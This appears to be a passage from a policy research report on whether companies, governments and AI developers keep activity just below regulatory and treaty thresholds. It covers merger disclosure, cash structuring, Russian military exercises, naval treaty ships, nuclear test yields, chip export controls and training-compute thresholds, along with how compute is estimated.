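A listed American company has to tell investors promptly when it completes an acquisition worth at least 10% of its own assets. Antitrust officials can read these announcements too. This matters most for mergers below the premerger notification threshold, which the officials might otherwise never notice.

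In *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, Barrios and Wollmann (2022) compared these smaller mergers on either side of the 10% line. At the line, the share reported to investors rose by about 34 percentage points, and the share between companies in the same industry fell by about 11 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of reporting itself, which lowered the share of mergers between likely competitors by about 32 points. Larger mergers, which the officials already knew about, showed no such fall.

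In a 2023 appendix, however, Barrios and Wollmann found no excess of deals just below 10%, although the number of same-industry deals dropped just above it. This is probably because the ratio of price to the acquirer's assets is hard to manipulate. Outside auditors check the assets, and the price must include future payments, weighted by how likely they are. Under the merger notification rules, the buyer's board has much more say over whether such payments count.

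Some companies seem to have abandoned their deals instead of adjusting them, and others may have broken the rule and kept quiet. A disclosure duty can therefore change behaviour without producing a cluster just below the threshold.

### How small delays add up

Most growing companies don't stay below a threshold forever. Columbia Business School quotes Ewens as saying that manipulating a company's float takes effort, and that "You're going to cross that threshold eventually." But even a delay can have lasting effects, because a company that holds back this year starts next year smaller.

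*Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studied this effect at a Finnish tax threshold. Until the end of 2009, many firms paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their yearly capital depreciation, the value their equipment and buildings lost in their accounts, exceeded €50,500.

In the simplest version of their model, a firm is either small or large. Each year a small firm becomes large with probability q, and a large firm becomes small with probability h. The share of large firms eventually settles at q/(q + h). If the threshold puts off a fraction p of the firms that would have crossed it, that share falls to

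(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + h)

Suppose q is 2% and h is 8%, so that a fifth of firms are large. If 18% of the firms about to cross hold back, the number of large firms is only about 1.4% lower after one year, nearly 10% lower after ten years, and 15% lower in the long run.

The 18% is close to the Finnish estimate, which Jysmä and colleagues got by comparing the growth of firms near the threshold with the growth of firms further below. They then used data from 2005 to 2007 to predict the distribution of firms without the threshold, and the prediction closely matched the actual one in 2011 to 2013, after the government abolished the higher rate. The threshold had reduced the number of firms above it by about 18%, and the shortfall extended to firms more than eight times as large as the threshold. Measuring only the cluster just below €50,500 would have missed most of this reduction.

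The finding suggests another explanation for the French firm sizes. Garicano and colleagues interpreted the lower line among larger firms as evidence of a cost that grows with every worker. In Jysmä and colleagues' model, a fixed cost can also lower the whole line, because fewer firms grow past the threshold.

A payroll tax gives firms a stronger reason to hold back than most reporting duties do, so the 18% probably doesn't apply to those duties. But the mechanism only requires that some firms hold back and that next year's size depends on this year's. The same is true of wealth. If the French taxpayers' reported wealth grew half a percentage point more slowly every year, it would be about 5% lower after ten years. Mergers are different because a company that keeps one deal small can still make the next one as large as it likes.

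### Why splitting cash deposits is a crime

Splitting a company to stay below a threshold in Germany typically costs well over €20,000 in fees, according to Bernard and colleagues, and the owner then has to keep separate accounts for each company. Splitting a cash deposit takes only a second trip to the bank. American banks have to add together the cash they know a customer has deposited on the same day, but the customer can avoid this by depositing the rest the next day.

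For years it was unclear whether customers could legally split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. The duty to report falls on the bank, and a bank that receives $9,000 has nothing to report. In 1985 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Theodore Anzalone, who had bought a series of bank cheques for less than $10,000 each, because the law didn't clearly forbid customers to do this. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986.

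Splitting up cash transactions, known as structuring, is a crime only if the customer does it to evade a reporting requirement. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors now have to show that the customer knew about the bank's duty to report and split the cash to evade it, but not that the money came from a crime.

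A shop that takes in $8,000 a day and deposits it every evening commits no offence, although its bank records may look just like those of someone who illegally splits up deposits to avoid a report, which is known as structuring. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from a crime or the owner was trying to hide one.

### When reporting alone was enough

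Reporting changed behaviour mainly when it gave others information they could use against the person or company reporting. Bernard and colleagues found that companies bunched below disclosure thresholds mostly after a European directive put their accounts online, where competitors could easily find them. Bunching below the audit thresholds was not concentrated in those years. Profitable and fast-growing companies, which have more to hide from competitors, were more likely to stay below the thresholds.

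Companies didn't visibly bunch below thresholds that required little extra disclosure, such as those that added only a cash flow statement. Before 2012, the main advantage of a float below $700 million was 15 extra days to file reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no cluster of companies just below that level. The cluster appeared only after Congress added the exemptions from disclosure and auditing.

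Firms also needed an easy way to stay below the threshold. Listed companies could borrow money and pay it to shareholders, and Spanish firms could leave sales off their books. Even so, about two-thirds of the Spanish firms just above €6 million accepted the extra auditors. Some presumably had nothing to hide, and others may have found hiding sales more trouble than the audits.

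## Military exercises, warships and chips kept just under a limit

Some governments have fitted their exercises, warships or nuclear tests to a limit in an international agreement. Like companies, they have rivals who can use what they disclose. These cases resemble an AI treaty more closely than French companies limiting their payrolls do, because the parties are states and no court can easily punish them. But economists need many more cases to measure bunching than ten exercises or four torpedo boats, each of which was a deliberate decision. The evidence is what governments declared, what outsiders estimated and what officials occasionally admitted afterwards.

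### Exercises just under 13,000 troops

European states tell each other about large military exercises so that nobody mistakes one for the start of an invasion, or uses one to hide an invasion. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required notice of exercises with 25,000 or more people, according to the OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Later agreements lowered that number. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, describes the 2011 version, which 57 states adopted and which is politically but not legally binding. It has two main thresholds:

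- **Notification:** from 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, a state must tell the others at least 42 days ahead
- **Observation:** from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, it must also invite them to send observers

Both are reporting thresholds, because an exercise that crosses them is still lawful. Observation is the heavier duty, since foreign officers come to watch the exercise.

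After a large Russian exercise in 2017, NATO (2017) listed the size of Russia's main exercise each year as Russia had announced it, with outside estimates where they existed:

| Exercise | Military district | Troops announced | Troops estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | North Caucasus | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Western | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Vostok 2010 | Eastern | 20,000 | – |
| Tsentr 2011 | Central | 12,000 | 12,000 |
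| Kavkaz 2012 | Southern | 8,000 | – |
| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

The Vienna Document covers Russia only as far east as the Urals, and NATO treats the Central and Eastern districts as outside it, so exercises there provide a rough placebo test. All six exercises in the west and south had fewer than 13,000 announced troops, and four of them had between 11,900 and 12,700. Three of the four exercises elsewhere had 20,000 or more. If region made no difference, the chance that all three large exercises would fall outside the west and south is 1 in 30.

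This is suggestive, but an army may want different exercises in different regions. Tsentr 2011 also had only 12,000 troops, and NATO's table also puts its actual size at 12,000, so Russia sometimes held an exercise of about that size without any reason to stay under the threshold.

### What Zapad 2017 involved

Russia and Belarus hold a joint exercise called Zapad every four years. The official announcement, in Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus* (2017), gave a total of about 12,700 troops, 300 below the observation threshold, with about 10,200 of them in Belarus. Belarus notified the other states on 2 August, 43 days before the exercise began. Russia didn't notify anyone, because it counted no more than 2,500 troops on its own territory.

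Outside estimates were much higher but varied. Senior NATO figures spoke of 100,000 troops before the exercise started. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, saw no evidence for that number and cited two analysts' estimates of about 45,000 and 48,000. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* still uses 100,000.

The dispute is mainly about the troops in Russia. On the day before the exercise ended, Belarus reported 10,175 troops in its territory, and NATO estimated about 12,000 there. Russia was training soldiers in every military district, and outsiders couldn't tell which of them belonged to Zapad. Giles points out that counting NATO's activities in the same way would combine many small, unrelated exercises into one huge one.

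The estimate of 48,000 includes about 23,000 troops in the areas officially reserved for the exercise. That narrower count avoids most of the problem and is still far above 13,000. It is also an estimate, but it's the best reason to think the declared total was too low.

Observers might have settled how big the exercise was, but the foreign officials Belarus invited as guests, about 90 in all, had little chance to check. One of them, a staff member of a US government commission, described the visit in the Helsinki Commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017). The guests had a briefing on one day and watched a live-fire demonstration on the next.

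Russian officials have sometimes given larger numbers themselves. Russia announced 8,000 troops for Kavkaz 2008, but RUSI's *Zapad-2017* reports that official Russian sources later put the number at 15,000. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper at the time that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. In 2021, the chief of Russia's general staff said 20,000 troops had exercised at a single training area on one day, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service.

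Such statements are better evidence than outside estimates, but a government with reason to understate an exercise beforehand may also exaggerate it afterwards to look strong. President Putin said that 100,000 people took part in Zapad 2025. Lithuania's State Security Department put the real number at up to 30,000 and thought it highly likely that he had exaggerated as a show of strength.

### Dividing an exercise into parts

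Russia announced that up to 200,000 people would take part in Zapad 2021, about 15 times the observation threshold of 13,000. Belarus declared 12,800 on its territory, according to OSW's *The Zapad-2021 exercises* (2021), and Russia's defence ministry said that fewer than 6,400 would be under a single command on the Russian side. Counted this way, no single exercise reached the threshold, and NATO received no invitation to observe (The Moscow Times' *Russia, Belarus Launch Massive Zapad-2021 Military Drills as NATO Watches* (2021)). This is splitting, much like a customer's two cash deposits of $9,000, except that Russia published the total.

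OSW, a Polish research institute, didn't believe the figure of 6,400 either. It calculated that as many as 96,000 troops could be present across all the sites in the final phase.

Another way around the thresholds is to hold an exercise without warning the troops involved. A state then only has to notify the others when the exercise starts, and it doesn't have to invite observers if the exercise lasts less than 72 hours. Russia began to hold these "snap" exercises regularly after 2013. Its chief of general staff counted 24 large ones by November 2017, and NATO cites reports that some involved about 150,000 troops. The exception is reasonable because an army can't test its readiness with six weeks' warning, but it lets the largest exercises go ahead without advance notice.

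Sources disagree on whether any of this violated the Vienna Document. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, Russia keeps to the letter of the document, which is why Western officials usually speak of loopholes. Shakirov, a Russian analyst, also says these activities follow the formal commitments, but Giles calls the practice "persistent misreporting". Snap exercises are clearly allowed. Splitting an exercise is lawful if the parts really are separate, but a false headcount would be a breach.

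Western states proposed lowering the thresholds, but changing the Vienna Document requires consensus, so Russia can block a change that would affect its own exercises. States failed to agree on a new version at a special meeting in November 2016. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE later referred to a joint proposal by 34 states. A Russian diplomat said that even a technical reissue "makes no sense" amid confrontation with NATO (TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*).

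States had agreed on a partial fix in 2012, when Russia itself proposed a rule on giving notice of major exercises below the thresholds. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) still describes reassessing the notification and observation rules as something the OSCE could do.

Governments can also be more open than the rules require. Belarus first said its part of Zapad 2025 would involve around 13,000 troops, then halved the number. The lower figure removed its duty to invite observers, but it invited all the Vienna Document states anyway, including Ukraine, according to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025). A state that invites observers voluntarily can decide what they see, as the visitors in 2017 found.

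### Warships of 10,000 tons and 600 tons

Navies designed ships around treaty limits a century ago. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the number of battleships the main naval powers could have. It limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes the resulting competition in "treaty cruisers", which were built to the 10,000-ton limit and carried several 8-inch guns. France and Japan in particular built cruisers and submarines to make up for their weaker battleship fleets.

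The clustering of cruisers at 10,000 tons was lawful, and it shows little about avoidance because larger cruisers were banned. It does show that a maximum can become the normal size, since a navy that built 7,000-ton cruisers would have been outgunned by rivals that used the full allowance.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 8, in the official text held by the National Library of New Zealand, exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Every destroyer Japan built used up some of its permitted tonnage, but a 600-ton boat used up none. This created a notch at 600 tons, where exceeding the limit used up part of a fixed quota rather than adding paperwork.

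Japan designed the Chidori class of torpedo boats to fit just under that limit (Rickard 2018, *Chidori Class Torpedo Boat*). They had three 12.7 cm guns and four torpedo tubes, and the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents, rates their performance as no worse than that of a second-class destroyer. According to Navypedia, weapons made up 22.7% of their displacement, and they were much more heavily armed than French and Italian torpedo boats built under the same treaty.

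The weapons made the boats top-heavy. The *Tomozuru* entered service on 24 February 1934 and capsized on 12 March in rough seas during night torpedo training. Only 13 of the 113 people on board survived. The navy then checked the stability of every ship it had recently completed or was still building. It rebuilt the *Tomozuru* and its sister ships with smaller guns and half as many torpedo tubes.

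The treaty limited weight, but the Japanese navy didn't want to give up firepower, so its designers put a destroyer's weapons on a much lighter hull. They could do this only by making the ship less stable, which the treaty didn't measure. In the square-root model, by contrast, the actor settles for something slightly smaller.

These boats were publicly known. The day after the accident, a New Zealand newspaper described the *Tomozuru* as "a 527 tonner" (Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934)). The limit applied to standard displacement, which leaves out fuel, so a boat that counted as 600 tons could weigh about 800 tons fully loaded.

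The next naval treaty, in 1936, limited the term "small craft" to vessels of up to 100 tons, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. That might have discouraged other navies from building small destroyers under another name. But it didn't bind Japan, which had taken the most advantage of the old definition, because Japan had walked out of the negotiations and didn't sign.

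### Nuclear tests of about 150 kilotons

Everyone could see roughly how large the warships were, but the size of nuclear tests was disputed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, an explosive force equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. They didn't ratify it until 1990, but both said in the meantime that they would respect the limit. The dispute was over whether the largest Soviet tests were just under the limit or over it.

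American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves recorded at stations outside the Soviet Union. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so if the measured yield was 150 kilotons, analysts could be 95% certain only that the actual yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons.

With errors that large, perfect compliance would have looked like frequent cheating. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A factor of two at 95% confidence then means a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.35. If every Soviet test had been exactly 150 kilotons:

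- half of the estimates would have been above 150 kilotons
- about one in five would have been above 200 kilotons
- about one in 40 would have been above 300 kilotons

Cheating would also have been hard to detect. A test of 200 kilotons, a third over the limit, would have produced an estimate above 300 kilotons only about one time in eight. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports that sceptics therefore called the treaty unverifiable.

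Combining many tests partly cancels out random errors in the yield estimates, but it could not correct a systematic error in how analysts read the Soviet signals. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that analysts had not properly allowed for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. The rock under Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan sends out a stronger signal than an equally large one in Nevada. Analysts who judged the Soviet signals by Nevada's standard therefore overestimated every yield.

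The Reagan administration nevertheless declared that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured arms control, called this conclusion false. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, which reviewed studies of all the estimated yields at the Soviet sites. In the passage the Federation quoted, the office concluded that the spread of yields was consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit.

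The many tests near the limit were not a sign of cheating in this case. If the Soviet Union was holding the largest tests it lawfully could, the estimates would have clustered around 150 kilotons, with some above and some below because of measurement error. The studies could distinguish this pattern from regular tests above the limit only after correcting for geology.

The two governments responded by keeping the limit and changing how they measured yields. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the American preference for CORRTEX, a technique that works close to the explosion instead of thousands of kilometres away. It times how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in the ground. The countries then held the Joint Verification Experiments, in which experts from both sides compared ways to measure yield, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

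These negotiations lasted from 1982 to 1990. Van der Vink and Paine write that the talks produced new verification procedures and changed opinions about Soviet compliance. They also accuse opponents of a complete test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties to make seismic methods look fatally flawed. The factor-of-two uncertainty was a limitation, but it didn't justify an accusation about a particular test or a claim that the treaty couldn't be verified.

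### Chips designed to an export limit

The US Commerce Department can change its export rules without asking the companies or countries they affect. On 7 October 2022 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Training a large AI model requires thousands of connected chips, so the speed of the connections matters as well as the speed of each chip.

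Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, created the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market as versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower connections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that companies developed such chips legally and that Nvidia designed its Chinese versions to stay within the limit on connection speed. Nvidia openly sold them as products that complied with the rule. But BIS believed the chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

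The chip designers had to compromise less than the Japanese navy. A chip was restricted only if it exceeded both limits, so they could reduce its connection speed and leave its processing power alone. If BIS was right, they gave up very little of what their customers wanted.

A year later, in October 2023, BIS issued a new rule. According to BIS, the rule stopped using connection speed as a measure and restricted a chip if it exceeded a limit on either total processing performance or performance density. Total processing performance combines the number of operations per second with their precision, and performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. According to Export Compliance Daily and Mondaq, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

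The density limit makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a chip with a total performance of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 7.5. Cutting it in half gives two chips with a performance of 3,000 each, under the 4,800 limit, but both still have a density of 7.5 and need a licence. Officials wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. Four chips with a performance of 1,500 each would escape the licence requirement, but the buyer would have to connect many more chips to do the same work.

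BIS also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the new limits. For data-centre chips, this notification band covers those with a total performance of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and those with a total performance of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. The government could then see what companies were selling near the limit and decide whether to object. The notification band relates to the new limits much as a declaration tier relates to a compute cap in an AI agreement.

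The wider rule also affected products that nobody had designed to avoid the old one. Digitimes lists the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, among the affected chips, along with the A800 and H800. According to Baker McKenzie, the rule exempts some chips that aren't for data centres, but not gaming chips with a total performance of 4,800 or more.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, both just below the notification band. Its processing power was only about 15% of the H100's, so the new limits had forced a much larger cut than the old ones. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Neither limit covers memory speed, which matters a lot for running trained models.

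In April 2025 Nvidia reported in a regulatory filing that the US government now required an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed. The government had dropped connection speed from its rules in 2023, and memory speed was a new criterion. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20.

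## Compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals, and the training runs near them

While export controls apply to chips, other rules apply to what developers do with them, starting at a fixed amount of training compute. As of December 2026, the European Union, California and New York have such thresholds in law. No international agreement with a declaration tier or a compute cap is in force.

### The EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP

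The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that match the most advanced ones and could do damage across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

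Developers usually know early how much compute a run will use because they assign chips to it before it starts, according to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends. The developer must give its compute estimate and explain how it arrived at the figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

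Notifying is easier than meeting the other duties that the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists, which include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. Developers who release such a model openly also lose their exemptions from some paperwork. The 10^25 threshold therefore resembles the French threshold at 50 employees more than a pure reporting threshold. The Commission has enforced these duties with fines only since 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

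A developer that trains a model with just under 10^25 FLOP may still face the extra duties, because the Commission can put the model in the same category if it judges it equal to the most advanced ones. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than those, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees.

If a company shrinks a large model into a smaller one, the Commission counts the large model's compute when it decides whether the small one is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could add almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP,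 about twice the main threshold, and stay exempt. Activity might therefore also bunch just below the one-third limit.

### American thresholds at 10^26 FLOP

The United States briefly had something closer to a pure reporting threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Developers had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, but they didn't need its permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

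California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

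### Tiers and caps in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international AI agreement. Four of them specify amounts of training compute. Besides the treaty by Scher and colleagues, these are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, all from 2025:

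| Proposal | Tier | What a run above the tier needs | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | A licence | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | A licence | 10^27 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | – | 10^25 FLOP |

Each of these tiers requires more than a declaration. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a state must report a run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, including all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty began has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP.

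Proposed thresholds vary widely. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, ten thousand times lower than the tier in *A Narrow Path*. The 10^25 FLOP figure is a tier in two proposals, a cap in another and the EU's threshold for extra duties, so a developer that stopped just short of it could have any of these in mind, or could just prefer a round number.

Scher and colleagues set their tier at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. They write that such a run takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the calculation is

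10^22 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

This assumes that the chips run at full speed. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of full speed, according to *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. At those rates the run would take two to three and a half weeks. At the rental price Epoch AI uses, about $2 an hour for an H100, it would cost roughly $11,000 to $19,000. Many university groups could afford that, so a tier at 10^22 FLOP would affect far more people than one at 10^25.

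The result also depends on how operations are counted. Scher and colleagues convert them to their 16-bit equivalent, or use the raw number if that is higher. Epoch AI uses the raw number. Suppose a run performs 6 × 10^21 operations on 32-bit numbers, and each counts as two 16-bit ones. Under the treaty the run would count as 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval, while Epoch AI's database would show it well below the tier. An inspector and an outside researcher could disagree about the run even if nobody had misreported anything.

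### How many models lie above each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, wrote in April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 2 exceeded 10^26. The most detailed public list, from Epoch AI, ends in the middle of that year. It has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI names another 22 that are probably below but might not be. The figures for the other lines come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and from Scher and colleagues:

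| Training compute | Where the line appears | Known models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Tier in Scher and colleagues' treaty | No reliable count |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU's rough test for a general-purpose model | At least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^24 FLOP | Cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold, two treaty tiers, one cap | 33 (mid-2025) |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | 2 (mid-2025) |
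| 10^27 FLOP | Two treaty caps | None |

These counts are old for such a fast-moving field. Developers announced roughly two new models above 10^25 FLOP every month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If that pace merely held, there would be nearly 70 by now. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. No public count has replaced that forecast.

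The empty last row is probably out of date as well. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies have since released much stronger models without disclosing their training compute. According to the same summary, training compute grows about fivefold a year. If the largest runs kept to that trend, they would now be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, above the highest proposed cap.

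### The models closest to the lines

Epoch AI gives a training compute figure for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and it included the other 8 because of their performance or their developer's resources. Fourteen of the figures are between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 9 are between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and 2 are above 10^26.

Six of the 14 models on the list are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Bunching below the threshold should leave that range unusually empty. But the list starts at 10^25, so we can't tell from it whether even more models are just below. Several known models are, including Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, but nobody has counted the models below the threshold as carefully as those above it.

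The list covers models on both sides of 10^26 FLOP. Nine are within a factor of three below the line, and only Claude Opus 4, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26, is within a factor of three above it. This drop more likely reflects the date than bunching, because in mid-2025 hardly anyone had trained a model that large. The closest of the nine is GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer who wanted to stay under 10^26 had no need to stop 36% short of it.

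The two models Kumar and Manning place above 10^26 can't be the same two as on Epoch AI's list, because that list includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, a month after their paper. Someone must have revised the estimate for at least one model across that threshold.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Some developers publish their training compute, but many don't, so Epoch AI works it out from whatever they disclose. The best method is to count the operations. In a language model, processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is

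compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed in training

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure on Epoch AI's list. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

When a developer describes its hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they probably reached. OpenAI said that one version of its 2020 image model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30% of full speed the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50%, it would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The run would have crossed the tier in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty at 50% of full speed but not at 30%.

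When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI checked this method on known models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method wrongly placed two models above the EU threshold. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2 × 10^25 for the middle-sized model in the Llama 3 family, which took 6.3 × 10^24.

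Epoch AI labels its records by confidence. It expects a "confident" figure to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Taken literally, that margin gives a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes every threshold from the cap in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty to the American ones.

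Errors this large would hide even perfect bunching. Suppose 100 developers all stopped at exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and researchers estimated each run from test scores, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. About 46 estimates would be above 10^25, and only about 4 would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. With Epoch AI's "confident" accuracy, the figures would be 44 and 6. Outside estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had the same problem, with smaller errors.

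Some estimates near the threshold depend on judgement calls. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that the model must have taken at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. That may well be right, but this choice moved the model from just below the EU threshold to the threshold itself.

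### Runs that nobody outside can see

Public databases list announced models, so they can miss training runs that a treaty tier would cover. A company may use a model only internally, or abandon a run that goes badly. Epoch AI writes that the largest models at any given time probably become public, but smaller ones may not.

Even announced models often lack a compute figure. Of the 70 or so new models from 2023 that Epoch AI considers notable, 44 have one. Epoch AI also doesn't count further training separately, so it lists DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built from, DeepSeek-V3, as a single entry. A treaty with a separate limit on further training would require a figure for each.

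Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, as Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). That is over 270 a year at one site, whereas public models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP appeared at a rate of about 24 a year in 2024. Companies use most of their chips for experiments and serving customers, so the real number of such runs must be much lower than their data centres could do. But the public models could easily be a minority of the runs above the threshold.

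### Has anyone shown bunching?

Nobody has shown that developers keep training runs just below a compute threshold, and the public data couldn't currently show it even if it were happening. Epoch AI's list has only 14 models between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, too few to distinguish even a 40% excess from chance. Most models on the list also came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so they are more useful for showing what sizes developers chose before the rule applied.

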